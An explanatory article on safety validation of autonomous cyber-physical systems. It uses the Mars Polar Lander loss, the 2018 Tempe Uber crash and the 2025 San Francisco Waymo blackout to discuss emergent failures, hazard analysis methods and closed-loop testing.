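# Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems: Emergent Failures and Rare Events

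## What safety validation is

Safety validation checks whether an autonomous system behaves safely in the conditions where people will use it. It deals with cyber-physical systems, which combine software and physical parts and act over time, such as driverless cars, self-steering ships and the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners. A failure can kill people, so developers have to look for failures before release. They do much of this in simulation, because staging dangerous situations on real roads is risky and expensive.

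*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general framework for safety validation. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies that framework to ships. The field's current synthesis is the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026). According to Penguin Random House, it covers sampling methods, which involve running a system many times and looking for failures, and formal methods, which use mathematical reasoning about what the system can do.

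A simple example shows how the framework works. A driverless car approaches a crosswalk on an empty street as a pedestrian starts to cross. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated this scene in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, and Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) reused it with slightly different numbers in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*. In the later version, the car starts 35 m from the crosswalk at 11.7 m/s (about 26 mph). The pedestrian starts 4 m from the center of the car's lane and walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. If neither changes speed, the pedestrian reaches the center of the lane after 2.7 seconds and is only half a meter past it when the car arrives at 3.0 seconds. The car therefore has to stop, which takes about 34 m of the available 35 m at its comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s².

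### Validation and verification

Validation checks whether a product does its job in the place where people will use it, while verification checks whether it meets its written requirements. Under NASA's guidance, engineers must verify a product by showing that it complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements. To validate it, they must show that it achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment, and NASA wants them to keep asking whether they are "building the right product".

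The car that Koren and colleagues tested could pass the first check and fail the second. Its software is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for a driver who holds a chosen speed and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues made it treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. Suppose the written requirement is "the car shall brake for the nearest pedestrian in the road". The software meets that requirement, but it ignores anyone still on the sidewalk, so a person who steps off the curb at an ordinary pace can enter the car's path too late for it to stop. The fault is in the requirement, so checking the software against it more carefully would not reveal the problem. Koren and colleagues knew the car was unsafe and wanted to see whether an automatic search would expose this. It did, and their remedy was to extend the car's sensing beyond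 the curb.

Researchers don't always follow these definitions. Those in formal methods use "verification" more strictly, to mean a proof that every possible behavior of a system satisfies a property. Sitorus and colleagues point out that the search for failures is called verification in one literature and validation in another. Corso and colleagues prefer "validation" because they are considering full-scale prototypes in simulated operating environments.

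### Black boxes and white boxes

White-box methods use knowledge of how the system works internally, while black-box methods only run the system and observe the result. Gray-box methods use partial knowledge of the system's internals.

Sometimes the tester has to work without seeing inside the system. Ship simulators often combine models from several suppliers, who deliver them as compiled code to hide the algorithms and protect their intellectual property. Stanford AI Lab describes a more restricted case, a test of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the testers could not see the simulator's state. They could set only the seed of its random number generator, but they still found failures.

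Even when nothing is secret, a company may have to treat its own product as a black box, because it can read every weight in its neural network and still not understand how the network behaves. Researchers have proved properties of small networks by analyzing the weights, but these techniques do not scale to networks with millions or billions of weights.

A white-box proof can establish that no failure exists, within the limits of its mathematical model, but black-box testing can't give that guarantee. It reveals only the failures that its runs happen to hit, so a long series of runs without a failure raises confidence but doesn't prove the system safe. Corso and colleagues accept this limitation because black-box testing is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems.

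### The model

In Corso and colleagues' framework, the system under test is the car, with its sensors, software and brakes. The environment is everything the car interacts with, here the road and the pedestrian. Disturbances are the things that vary from run to run and a tester can set.

Koren and colleagues describe the disturbance at each time step with six numbers per pedestrian. Two give the pedestrian's acceleration, along the road and across it. Two are errors in the position that the car's sensors report, and two are errors in the reported velocity. A whole run has a sequence of these disturbances, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_N). Corso and Kochenderfer simulate in steps of 0.2 seconds, so three seconds at the crosswalk take 15 steps, and x is a list of 90 numbers for one pedestrian.

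Once the car and its environment are fixed, x determines everything that happens:

s = f(x)

Here s is the trajectory, the sequence of states that the car and pedestrian pass through, and f is the simulator, which turns the disturbances x into a trajectory. All the randomness in a run comes from x, so an engineer can replay a crash by running the simulator with the same x.

Some sequences are far more likely than others, and the framework represents this with a disturbance model, p(x). Corso and Kochenderfer give the pedestrian's acceleration a standard deviation of 1 m/s² in each direction and let it change only gradually. They treat sensor errors as independent from one step to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m for position in one of their two versions. Under that model, the error along one axis exceeds 0.6 m about once in 370 measurements, and the chance that two given consecutive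 measurements both do so is about 1 in 137,000. The second figure depends on the assumption of independence. A camera facing a low sun may be wrong for several steps in a row, and the model would then give a fairly ordinary event a probability near zero.

Testers can build p(x) from expert knowledge or from data. For a commercial self-driving truck, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) instead defines p(x) as a requirement on sensors in general. The requirement allows the typical error along the road to grow by 2 cm for every meter of distance to the nearest vehicle. A failure under this model counts against the specification, whichever sensor the truck carries. This avoids the expensive work of measuring the truck's own sensors, but p(x) no longer describes how often errors occur on the road, so a failure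 rate computed from it does not predict how often the truck will fail there.

### Writing a safety property down

A safety property is a statement that some bad event never happens, and a liveness property is a statement that some good event eventually happens. One collision with a pedestrian refutes the safety property "the car never hits a pedestrian", but no finite run can refute the liveness property "the car eventually reaches its destination", because the car might still arrive later. Adding a deadline makes the second statement refutable, since a 100-second run is long enough to show whether the car arrived within 100 seconds.

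Ordinary language leaves room for argument about what counts as the bad event, so engineers often write properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Corso and colleagues take an example from aviation. Large airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if one becomes a threat, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Its designated successor, which Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe, takes new sensor readings and reconsiders its advice once per second. Such a system should prevent near mid-air collisions. Let h be the horizontal distance between two aircraft in feet, and v the vertical distance. The property is then:

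□ ¬(h < 500 ∧ v < 100)

The square means "at all times", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula therefore means that the two aircraft are never less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Two aircraft that pass 300 feet apart horizontally and 1,000 feet apart vertically satisfy the property, but they violate it if they pass 400 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet apart vertically.

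Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, trace the 500-foot and 100-foot limits to a 1983 safety study of the airliner system. People who knew the early work told them that aircraft size was a main consideration. Near misses serve as a proxy for collisions because collisions are too rare to give good statistics; the aviation community generally assumes that near misses are at least ten times as common. For incident reports, the US Federal Aviation Administration instead defines a near miss as a separation of less than 500 feet, with no separate vertical limit. Aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically are about 447 feet from each other, so they meet the reporting definition and still satisfy the formula. Weinert and colleagues consider the 500-by-100-foot zone too large for encounters between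 small drones because it overstates the risk of collision.

For the crosswalk, Koren and colleagues used the obvious property, that the car and the pedestrian never collide, and found it too broad. In one of their scenarios the pedestrian starts only 2 m from the center of the lane, and the search returned runs in which the pedestrian turns and walks into the car. The designer learns nothing about the car from such a run. They propose counting only the collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of blame, and under a lenient definition, some crashes that a careful driver would have avoided would not count.

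### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues define three tasks on this model. In their definitions, ψ is the safety property, and f(x) ∉ ψ means that the trajectory that x produces violates the property.

Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the failure to which the disturbance model gives the highest likelihood:

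maximize p(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Failure probability estimation is the attempt to measure how often the system fails:

P_fail = E[I(x)], where I(x) = 1 if f(x) ∉ ψ, and I(x) = 0 otherwise

The E stands for the average over runs in which disturbances occur as often as p(x) specifies.

Suppose only four things could happen at the crosswalk. The pedestrian walks steadily across, with probability 0.9, and the car stops. The pedestrian hesitates at the curb, with probability 0.0989, and the car stops. The pedestrian runs out, with probability 0.001, and the car hits them. In the fourth case, with probability 0.0001, the pedestrian walks steadily but the sensors place them 2 m from their true position, and the car hits them. Finding either crash is enough for falsification. The most likely failure is the crash in which the pedestrian runs out. The failure probability is 0.001 + 0.0001,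 or 0.0011.

With 90 numbers in x, there are infinitely many ways to fail, and many individually unlikely failures can add up to a large risk. The likelihood of the single worst case is therefore a poor guide to P_fail, though it is a good guide to what an engineer should look at first. When Koren and colleagues moved the pedestrian's starting point back to 4 m from the center of the lane, their search soon found a collision in which the pedestrian does almost nothing unusual, which was the failure they attributed to the car.

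The answer also depends on p(x). Corso and Kochenderfer ran the same car software at the same crosswalk under two disturbance models. With fairly accurate sensors, the likely failure they found was a pedestrian who walks on at a nearly constant speed and meets the car at the crosswalk. They then raised the standard deviation of the position error from 0.2 m to 1 m and also made the velocity readings noisier. With these noisier sensors, the failure included a steady error in the measured walking speed, and the car misjudged where the pedestrian was.

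The failure rate in a search for failures can differ greatly from the system's failure probability. Warner and colleagues first ran their truck 2,000 times with sensor errors drawn at random from p(x), and it never collided. They then trained two search methods, on 1,000 runs each, to choose errors that lead to a crash. In 300 further runs per method, the truck collided in 94.6% of the runs with one method and in about 3% with the other. Neither figure measures how often the truck would crash under p(x), because the searches favored harmful errors. To estimate that probability from the search runs, a tester has to correct for this bias, for example by importance sampling.

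The tasks serve different people, since engineers repairing a system need examples of failure, while a regulator deciding whether to accept it needs a probability. Corso and colleagues therefore call a system safe if testers have explored the possible disturbances adequately and found no failure, or if the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. In both cases, someone has to choose a number for what counts as adequate or acceptable.

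### Five difficulties

The crosswalk example has one pedestrian, no traffic and a car with a known flaw. Corso and colleagues give five reasons why validating real systems is hard, which can be put as five questions.

1. If every part of a system works as its designers intended, how can the whole still fail, and how would a tester notice?
2. Streets and airspace are full of chance and hard to model, so how far can anyone trust a result from a simulated one?
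3. "The car shall not hit a pedestrian" is a statement about the pedestrian as well as the car; what, then, can a test of the car alone establish?
4. A failure is a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every time step. How can a search reach the few that end in a crash?
5. How can anyone measure the failure rate of a mature system that hardly ever fails?

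## Failures that arise from interactions between working parts

An emergent failure is a failure in which every part of a system meets its own specification and the harm comes from the way the parts interact. Suppose the system has n parts, and Sᵢ is the specification of part i. A trajectory s is then an emergent failure if:

s ∉ ψ, and the behavior of part i along s satisfies Sᵢ, for every i from 1 to n

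A trajectory can end in failure while every part meets its specification only if the specifications together permit that trajectory. Engineers who check each part against its own specification will then pass every part.

To check whether a crash was an emergent failure, engineers can record the inputs each part received during the run, feed them to that part alone and compare its output with its specification. In an emergent failure, every part passes this check. A leaking brake line fails it because the line no longer delivers the required pressure. A program in which someone typed a plus sign instead of a minus also fails, although nothing has worn out. So does a camera program that mistakes a person in a bulky costume for a shrub. The input is rare, but the program makes the same error when tested alone.

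The crosswalk car that ignored people on the sidewalk would also pass, but a single inadequate requirement explains that crash without any interaction between parts. Classification always depends on the specifications, and real specifications have gaps, so real accidents are harder to classify than a leaking brake line.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999. It stopped transmitting before it entered the atmosphere, as planned, and controllers never heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the spacecraft was probably lost because its software shut down the engines too early. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not exclude other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

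The lander's three legs unfolded about 1,500 m above the ground, while it still hung from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg signaled contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row from any leg as a landing.

When the legs unfolded, the jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal, which typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds in tests. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. Between those lengths, the result depends on when the signal starts. A 16-millisecond signal that starts at a random moment covers two readings about 60% of the time.

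The software stored any such signal as a landing. About a minute later, the radar detected that the lander was 40 m above the ground, the height at which the software could start acting on the sensors. The software first checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position. The jolt had ended and the sensors correctly showed no contact, so the software marked them as healthy, but it did not erase the stored landing. Because it now had a landing recorded from a healthy sensor, it cut the engines. The lander, which was descending at about 13 m/s, fell the remaining 40 m and hit the ground at about 22 m/s instead of the planned 2.4 m/s. One extra line of code that clears the stored value prevents this, and engineers added it to the lander planned for 2001.

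JPL traced the missing line to the way engineers had passed requirements down from the spacecraft to its software. The system requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the last part of the descent, but the software specification omitted this prohibition. It did require the software to start reading the sensors early to keep the processor load constant, a requirement that came from problems on previous missions. The software engineers therefore had a good reason to read the sensors while the legs were unfolding, but no written instruction to discard those readings.

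Several tests came close to exposing the problem. A test of the legs on June 16, 1997 showed the false signal, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent from the code review two weeks later. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running. An error in a drawing had led technicians to wire the sensors incorrectly, so the software received no signal. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check that the sensors worked, but nobody unfolded the legs again. In another test, the software correctly ignored a simulated sensor that was permanently on, which made the engineers more confident in the design. Engineers discovered the flaw only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines cut out prematurely.

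The sensors and legs behaved as their designers knew they would. The software also met its written specification, which required a landing signal after two consecutive readings from a good sensor but did not specify when those readings had to occur. But it violated the system requirements, and JPL refers to "software errors". The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which reviewed the loss separately, likewise blamed inadequate software design and system testing. The failure is emergent when judged against the software specification and a design error when judged against the system requirements. Tests of individual software units missed it because engineers wrote them to check the software specification.

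### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

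| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
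| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognized, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The system detected the woman in time but never determined where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it could not measure her direction of travel, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was.

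When Uber's system finally recognized the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, while the car travelled about 19 m. Uber had chosen this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After that, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

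The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off, as Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with the factory system on and perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

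Many of the parts met their specifications, and the system reported no sensor faults. The tracking software discarded old positions, braking was delayed, and the Volvo system was off, all by design. But the object classifier never identified the pedestrian as one, although it had a category for pedestrians. The operator was streaming a video on her phone, against company rules, and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

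Tempe is therefore not an emergent failure in the strict sense, because a classifier and a person both failed to do what their roles required. The interactions made those lapses fatal. Uber's engineers could accept a delay in braking because an operator was meant to be watching. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, because a new tablet made it easier to log events. Each decision had a technical or practical reason but removed a safeguard that another decision relied on. After the crash, Uber kept an object's history when its classification changed, phased out the braking delay, left Volvo's braking on and put a second operator back in the car.

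### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo was running about 1,000 driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker advises the car on what to do next but does not drive it.

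Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager later told city supervisors that the cars had coped well early on, but that their requests for confirmation increased in the evening and overloaded the system. Cars waiting in traffic for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

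According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), stops lasted two minutes or more, and an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the blackout. KQED reports more than 1,500 confused cars, but local television coverage collected in Ground News' *Waymo Execs Testify at San Francisco City Hall About Their Vehicles' Actions* gives that figure as the number of stops, which is more plausible for a fleet of about 1,000.

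This case comes closest to the definition. A car that asks for help at a dark junction is doing what its designers wanted, and there's no sign that the remote workers gave wrong answers. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, though, and other explanations are possible. Some experts suspected at the time that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would. The classification also depends on what Waymo required of its remote service. If the service had to answer within a certain time at any level of demand, it broke its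 specification and the failure was in that part. If the requirement covered only how a worker handles a request, every part may have met its specification.

### How a precaution fails at scale

Such a precaution can be safe for one car and fail for a fleet. In an invented example, every moving car needs a confirmation once every ten minutes, and each of 30 remote workers takes 30 seconds to handle a request. Together, the workers can handle 60 requests a minute.

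A single car stops for 30 seconds every ten minutes to request help, a minor delay compared with making a mistake at a dark junction. With 1,000 cars, requests arrive at 100 a minute. The workers handle 60, so the backlog grows by 40 a minute, and within three minutes more than 100 cars are standing still.

The backlog levels off because a stopped car sends no new requests. This happens when 600 cars are moving, since they send 60 requests a minute, as many as the workers can handle. The other 400 cars stand still, and each stop lasts 400/60 minutes, or about 6.7 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for other fleet sizes. It ignores random bunching of requests, which would cause some delays even in the smaller fleets.

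| Cars in the blackout | Cars standing still at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14 | 30 seconds |
| 600 | 29 | 30 seconds |
| 800 | 200 | 3.3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 400 | 6.7 minutes |

Beyond about 630 cars, every car added to the fleet adds one more to the number standing still, because the workers can keep only 600 moving. A test with one car, or even 300, would show only half-minute stops.

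Stopped cars can also cause further requests. If congestion makes each moving car ask for help every eight minutes instead of every ten, the number standing still rises from 400 to 520. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and said this is hard to untangle if the company treats each car as independent. If cars ask only once every 20 minutes, the workers can keep up, and only about 24 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment. Waymo took this approach of reducing requests when it began giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

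During the July 4 celebrations in 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in a San Francisco traffic jam and then blocked the road themselves, as Trock reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). The mayor then asked California to set statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

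### Safety as a property of the whole

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have accidents however well their parts are built. He meant systems whose parts interact in ways that operators cannot easily follow, and in which one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts and therefore interactions. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a matter of control. People and machines have to keep the system within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, whether or not anything has broken.

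Their shared argument is that a specification defines a part's outputs for given inputs, but other parts of a working system supply those inputs and act on the outputs. The same correct output can therefore be safe in one arrangement and dangerous in another. For example, cutting the engines is right on the ground but fatal at an altitude of 40 m, and engineers cannot tell which will happen by examining the engine controller alone.

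Reliability and safety are therefore different. A car that pulls over whenever its camera fails may be unreliable but still safe, while the lander's software was consistent in a dangerous way, since it would have repeated its fatal sequence every time it received the same signals. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on Perrow to criticize a common way of calculating risk, in which an organization multiplies the small failure probabilities of individual parts and then ignores the risk because the product is tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lander's engines could cut out early only if two independent parts broke, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The calculated risk would be one in a million, yet JPL concluded that, without anything being broken, at least one leg had almost certainly produced a false touchdown signal that the software accepted.

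A skeptic may reply that "emergent" only describes failures that nobody has analyzed yet. All three cases have ordinary explanations. Anyone who had compared the sensor measurements with the lander's code could have predicted the crash, and predicting the queue takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that people knew of the dangers behind famous disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and that organizations failed to act. They reject the idea that these were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions.

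The objection is right that these failures aren't mysterious, but they are defined by where their cause lies, not by mystery or surprise. The location of the cause determines which checks will miss them. An interaction is also much easier to explain after an accident than to find beforehand. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and an investigator knows which group to examine only after the accident.

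The skeptic is right that the label can serve as an excuse. A company that writes vague specifications can call almost any accident emergent, because no part will have violated them. After an accident, engineers can also turn an emergent failure into an ordinary one by adding the missing requirement, as the 2001 lander's engineers in effect did when they cleared the stored touchdown signal. Whether a failure was emergent thus depends on the specifications in force when it happened, not on whether someone should have foreseen it.

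### Looking for dangerous interactions in advance

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for possible failures before a system operates. They list the system's parts and the ways each could fail, then work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system and what would detect it. In a common version, they score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

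For the lander, one line might list the failure "touchdown sensor stuck on", the effect "engines stop too early" and the safeguard "software ignores stuck sensors". Invented scores of 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection give a product of 40 out of a possible 1,000. This danger is real, and the lander's software handled it correctly in testing. The false signal from unfolding legs is harder to list because it was normal behavior for a healthy sensor. An analyst could still have entered "brief false signal", but would have had to know or suspect that it occurred.

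System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, starts from the harm and works through the commands that could lead to it. It has four steps, shown here for the San Francisco blackout with the benefit of hindsight:

1. Analysts state the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. A loss might be "a patient dies because an ambulance is late", and the condition "a driverless car stands in the way of an emergency vehicle".
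2. They draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the information it gets back. Here the controllers include the cars' software, the remote workers, the managers who can suspend the service and the city's dispatchers.
3. They go through each command and ask when it would be dangerous. A command may be missing, or someone may give it when it does harm. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it may stop too soon or last too long. "The remote worker's confirmation arrives late while the car stands in a junction" is one entry, and "managers do not suspend the service during a citywide outage" is another.
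4. They look for ways in which each dangerous command could come about, including ways in which nothing breaks. A confirmation may be late because the network is down, or because hundreds of cars ask at once.

Engineers then turn the results into requirements. They might demand that a car clear the junction before it asks for help, or that managers halt new trips when the queue reaches a certain length.

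For the lander, the third step yields "the software stops the engines too early". Analysts can write this down without knowing of any faulty part, and in the fourth step they look for every signal that could cause it. In principle, this gives STPA an advantage over FMEA for emergent failures, but the comparison is a little unfair because anyone who knows how the lander was lost can pick out the right command.

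The lander's history also suggests that an analysis can identify the right failure without preventing it. After JPL lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, it formed a team of more than 50 senior specialists to examine the lander's upcoming descent. They used fault-tree analysis, which starts from a loss and works back through its possible causes. Their tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, the failure that the board later judged most probable. After reading the contractor's description of the software design and its tests, the team had no remaining concerns. STPA could have led to the same result, because its last step also relies on what people believe about how the parts behave.

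Neither method can reveal behavior that no analyst knows about or thinks to ask about, or show that its list is complete. The lander's mechanical engineers had measured the false signal, but the software engineers did not know about it. JPL therefore recommended that hardware engineers attend reviews of the software that uses their hardware, and that teams repeat any important test spoiled by a wiring or setup error.

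Both methods also provide little quantitative information. FMEA's likelihood scores are usually judgments about one part at a time, and STPA deliberately assigns no probabilities. In the invented blackout, either method could produce the entry "too many requests for help", but neither would show that the trouble starts at about 630 cars. Engineers have to calculate or simulate the whole fleet's behavior to find that number.

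## Why the system must be tested together with its environment

The parts of a system interact with one another, and the whole system interacts with the people and things around it. No engineer writes a specification for a pedestrian, which causes trouble for anyone who wants to establish that "the car never hits a pedestrian" by testing the car alone. The argument has four steps:

1. The property is a condition on two moving bodies. Whether a trajectory satisfies it depends on where both of them are at each moment.
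2. The car reacts to the pedestrian, because it chooses its actions from what its sensors report.
3. The pedestrian reacts to the car, and may stop, hurry or turn back depending on what it does.
4. The trajectory therefore depends on how both behave, so the same car can be safe with one pedestrian and dangerous with another. A test of the car alone cannot show which will happen.

In symbols, let oₜ be what the car senses at time step t, aₜ the action it takes, sₜ the state of the car and its surroundings, and xₜ the disturbances. Then:

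aₜ = C(oₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, aₜ, xₜ)

C is the car's rule for acting, and E describes how the world responds. The next observation, oₜ₊₁, comes from the new state, so an error in C changes the inputs C receives later. The simulator f, which turns disturbances into a trajectory, contains both C and E. Testing the car alone runs C on a list of inputs and leaves out E.

The same sensing error can be harmless or cause a collision, depending on how the pedestrian moves and how hard the car brakes. Suppose the car at the crosswalk fails to notice the pedestrian for one second. It travels 11.7 m in that time and has 23.3 m left. At its comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s², it cannot stop in time and reaches the crosswalk at about 6.6 m/s, three and a half seconds after the start. A pedestrian who walks steadily is by then 1.3 m past the middle of the lane, just clear of the 1.8 m wide car. A pedestrian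 who sees that the car isn't slowing and hesitates for half a second is only 0.6 m past the middle, and the car hits them. If the car brakes at 7 m/s² instead, it stops within 10 m and hits neither pedestrian.

### Accurate parts and unsafe systems

Developers usually describe a detector by its accuracy, but two detectors with the same accuracy can have lapses of very different lengths. Suppose two detectors each examine ten camera frames a second and miss a pedestrian in 3% of them. A one-second lapse requires ten misses in a row. If the first detector's errors are independent, the probability is 0.03¹⁰, or about 6 in 10¹⁶. If the second detector's errors are fully correlated, so that it misses the pedestrian in either all ten frames or none, the probability is 3%.

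Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the overall rate is still 3%, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.03 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.2%. That is much closer to the fully correlated case. Some correlation is hard to avoid, because a person in a dark coat against a dark wall looks much the same a tenth of a second later.

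In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model accident rates, taking into account how long lapses in perception last. In their model, an accident can happen only when there is a hazard on the road, such as a car braking ahead. For fast driving between junctions, they assume that a car that overlooks a hazard takes 0.8 seconds on average to either notice it or crash. They estimate how often hazards occur from recordings of human drivers. The same perception system can therefore have different accident rates on roads where hazards are more or less frequent.

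The accuracy of individual parts also falls far short of what engineers require of whole systems. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports a best accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. It contrasts this with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, which it describes as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because the 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper and counts errors per picture, while the report gives no unit, such as an hour of driving, for the 10⁻⁹. But a 3% error rate is 30 million times the baseline, so a more recent figure would hardly change the conclusion.

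The committee concluded that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close this gap, and that engineers have to design systems that are safer than their individual parts. They can add devices that detect faults, or radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) for when cameras fail. They can also use components that estimate the uncertainty of their outputs, so the system can take precautions when it is high.

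Extra sensors bring back the problem of correlated errors. If their errors were independent, three sensors that each miss 3% of pedestrians would all miss the same person in 2.7 of 100,000 cases, which is still 27,000 times the committee's baseline. But heavy snow can impair all three at once. How often this happens depends on the weather where people use the car, which a laboratory test of the sensors does not reveal.

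According to the National Academies, machine learning researchers have concentrated almost entirely on components in isolation. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same practice in work on digital twins, which are computer models that stay synchronized with a physical machine and help to control it. Developers of digital twins typically evaluate each component separately, although errors can spread from one to the next once they are connected.

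### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the system's outputs do not affect its later inputs. To test driving software this way, testers usually run it on a recording of a human's drive and compare its steering at each moment with the human's. Even if the software steers toward a wall, the next image comes from the human's safe drive. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. A simulator moves the car as the software commands and generates the view from the car's new position.

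Some tests close only part of the loop. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, distinguishes tests by where the car's observations come from and who controls the other road users:

| Test | What the car sees next | What other road users do |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | The next picture in the recording | Repeat their recorded movements |
| DriveE2E | The view from wherever it has driven | Repeat their recorded movements |
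| Typical closed loop | The view from wherever it has driven | Follow an algorithm that reacts to the car |

In the middle row, a car that brakes unexpectedly may be hit from behind by a recorded driver who would have braked in reality.

Developers usually start closed-loop testing with everything simulated and replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages:

- In model-in-the-loop testing, a mathematical model of the controller drives a simulated car. Engineers can find mistakes in the design before anyone writes the final code.
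- In software-in-the-loop testing, the actual code drives the simulated car on ordinary computers. This exposes programming errors, and engineers can run many tests in parallel.
- In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the code runs on the car's own computer, and the simulator supplies the signals that its sensors would send. The simulation has to keep pace with real time, so delays and overloaded processors show up.
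- On a test track, the real car uses its own sensors, brakes and tires, usually with dummies in place of pedestrians.

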